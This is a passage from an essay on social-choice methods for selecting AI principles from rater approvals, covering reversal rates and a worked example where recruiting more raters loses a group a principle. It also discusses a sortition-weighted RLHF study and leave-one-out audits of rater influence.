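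McCune and Graham-Squire write that in 36 of the 38 multi-seat cases, they could not find a suitable set of voters who all ranked the harmed candidate among their top k choices, where k is the number of seats. But their list of elections marks only two such cases, so the sentence probably has the finding backwards. If the list is right, nearly all the voters in these examples had a strong reason to prefer the other result.

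Earlier work on single-winner elections gives a similar range. McCune and Graham-Squire cite a rate of 0.5 per cent for American elections that went beyond the first round of counting, and theoretical estimates of about 0.4 to 5.6 per cent for three-candidate elections.

These figures don't estimate the rate for sequential PAV, sequential Phragmén or MES, because the voters ranked candidates and their votes were counted differently. It is unclear whether anyone has produced comparable figures from approval ballots. Participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on local projects, would be an obvious place to look.

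### Whether rare reversals are a fair price

A defender of sequential rules can accept all this and still prefer them to AV, which can leave a large minority with nothing. Someone who expects to be in the minority but doesn't yet know how everyone will vote could reasonably accept a small risk of a reversal in return for the guarantees of sequential Phragmén or MES.

That is a good argument against AV, but a weaker one against exact PAV, which satisfies both participation and the strongest of the proportionality conditions discussed earlier. A sequential rule mainly saves computing time over PAV. PAV is also vulnerable to raters dropping approvals, but this matters less here because honest raters don't drop them. A developer choosing ten principles from a few dozen could try an exact search first, and a reversal caused by skipping that search would hardly be unavoidable in the German court's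 sense. The defence is stronger when there are thousands of candidates.

Even if the failure is rare across elections, some groups may face a higher risk than others. In the 18-voter profile, the voters who lose out share a popular candidate with others and also support a less popular one. If a developer repeats the exercise with similar raters and candidates, the same people could lose out each time.

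### Recruiting more raters from a group

Every rating project misses some people, and seldom at random. Raters volunteer or answer an advertisement on a platform that some communities hardly use. They also skip questions outside their knowledge, so the gaps in the data may follow education or language. The usual remedy is to recruit more people from the missing groups, but this can backfire under a sequential rule.

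Suppose a developer uses approval ballots to choose three of four principles, and 270 raters have voted as follows:

- 80 approve {a, b};
- 80 approve {b, d};
- 80 approve {c, d};
- 20 approve {a} and ten approve {b}.

A further group of raters all approve {a, c}. The table shows the result for different sizes of this group.

| {a, c} raters | Share of all raters | Sequential PAV | Winners they approve | Exact PAV | Winners they approve |
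|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | {a, b, d} | 1 | {a, b, d} | 1 |
| 60 | 18% | {a, b, c} | 2 | {a, b, d} | 1 |
| 90 | 25% | {a, b, d} | 1 | {a, b, c} | 2 |
| 120 | 31% | {a, c, d} | 2 | {a, b, c} | 2 |

Suppose these raters come from a community that makes up a quarter of the model's users but only 18 per cent of the pool. To close the gap, the developer recruits 30 more of them, raising their number from 60 to 90. With 60, b won the first seat by 170 approvals to a's 160. With 90, a wins it by 190 to 170, and this halves the weight of the community's approvals for c. Principle d wins the second seat, and b beats c for the third by 90 points to 85. The community now has its proper share of the pool but has lost a principle it supports. The same loss occurs under sequential Phragmén when the group grows from 60 to 90. Under exact PAV, the added raters gain the community a second principle.

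The example is constructed, but it doesn't depend on a near-tie at the end. With alphabetical tie-breaking, sequential PAV gives the group only one winner at any size from 70 to 100.

Skipped items can have equally odd effects. Suppose that 30 of the 90 leave principle a blank because they don't understand its legal wording, though they would approve it if they did. Principle a then drops to 160 approvals, b and c take the first two seats, and a still wins the third, so the whole group gains a principle it would not have won if those 30 had answered.

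Recruitment can also backfire in reward-model training, though for a different reason. As the earlier example with response length showed, a model can fit a group's judgements better yet rank fewer of the group's pairs as its members would.

### Reweighting and resampling raters

A developer can also correct the pool without recruiting new raters, by giving some raters more weight or by drawing a representative sample. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tried both in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. Sortition means choosing people by lot, as organisers do for citizens' assemblies. The study used data from PRISM, which records who the raters are and had 1,394 raters with usable comparisons.

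The lottery draws panels of 145 raters that match the American adult population on seven attributes, including age, education and religion, to within a tenth of each target share. Among the lotteries that meet these quotas, it uses the one that makes the smallest individual chance of selection as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. Sana and colleagues compared four ways of training on the data:

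- the full pool, with every comparison counting equally;
- a hard panel, using only the 145 raters from one draw;
- a soft panel, using everyone but weighting each rater by her chance of selection;
- a subset of 230 raters that PRISM already labelled as representative of the United States.

They trained Llama models of three sizes with direct preference optimisation and tested them on the 75 principles that Huang and colleagues had gathered from the American public. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers to each question five times, in random order.

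For the largest model, with eight billion parameters, the hard panel beat the full pool in 61.8 per cent of comparisons and PRISM's own subset in 57.6 per cent. The soft panel beat the full pool in only 52.0 per cent. The overall ranking was the same at all three model sizes, and the soft panel's lead over the full pool grew with model size.

These results favour representative panels, but they don't show that representativeness caused the gain. Sana and colleagues prove that the soft panel's training objective equals the average of the hard panel's objective over all the panels the lottery could draw. If better weighting were the main cause, the two should have done about equally well. The hard panel's larger advantage may come from the particular 145 people drawn, or from repeated training on a tenth of the data. The panels ranked in the same order after shorter training runs, which changed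 the model's weights less, so the size of the changes doesn't explain the hard panel's lead. Training on several panels would show how much of that lead depends on who was drawn.

The comparison between the soft panel and the full pool is also confounded. Both panel methods average each rater's comparisons, so a rater who labelled 100 pairs has no more influence than an equally weighted rater who labelled ten. The full pool did not do this, and the difference might explain some or all of the two-point gain. In addition, the judge was a language model, and only 56 of the 145 panellists were in the United States, although the panel matched American demographics.

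Quotas change what recruitment achieves. If a group must fill about 20 of the 145 places, each volunteer from it has about a one-in-two chance of selection when 40 volunteer, and a one-in-four chance when 80 do. Doubling the volunteers leaves the group's total weight roughly unchanged but gives a better picture of what its members think. This resembles the German court's suggestion of basing a state's seats on population instead of turnout.

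However, correct weights don't fix a sequential rule. In the table above, giving each of the 60 {a, c} raters a weight of 1.5 has the same effect as recruiting 30 more, and the group again loses principle c. Weighted training doesn't fill seats in order, but Sana and colleagues did not test whether any group would have preferred a model trained without its data.

### Auditing a selection by removing ballots

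The Scottish method of removing ballots and counting again works for any committee rule, and a developer who holds all the ballots can use it before announcing a result. The steps are simple:

1. Fix the tie-breaking order and run the rule on all the ballots.
2. Remove one rater's ballot, run the rule again, and count how many winners she approves in each result.
3. Put the ballot back and repeat for every other rater.
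4. Report how many raters would have done better absent, how many would have done worse, and by how many winners.

Raters with identical ballots can share one audit run, so six runs cover everyone in the 18-voter profile. Each of the four {a, c} voters would have had one more winner she approves of if she alone had stayed away. For each of the other 14, staying away alone would not have changed the number of winners she approves of.

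An audit should remove different fractions of each group of raters, including groups with identical ballots and groups that share a background or a language. Removing one person at a time, or a whole group at once, can miss a reversal. In the example with 90 {a, c} raters, no single absence changes the result. If all 90 are missing, principle a still wins, so they still have one winner they approve. The reversal appears only if between 21 and 50 of them are missing. Since nobody can try every possible subset, finding no reversal is evidence against one but doesn't rule it out.

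Like the participation criterion, the audit treats the ballots as honest and counts every approved winner equally. If raters have said which principles matter most to them, the developer can check whether any rater lost a favourite but kept the same number of approved winners.

Each removal requires retraining the reward model, so testing groups of raters is more realistic than testing every rater. Before training, the developer should set aside some of each group's judgements and use them to compare models trained with and without the rest of that group's data. Otherwise the model trained with the group's data has an unfair advantage, because its training data includes the judgements used to test it. The developer should also train each version several times with different random seeds, because results vary by chance. If the model trained without a group's data repeatedly ranks more of the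 group's held-out pairs correctly, the group's honest feedback has probably made the model worse for its own members.
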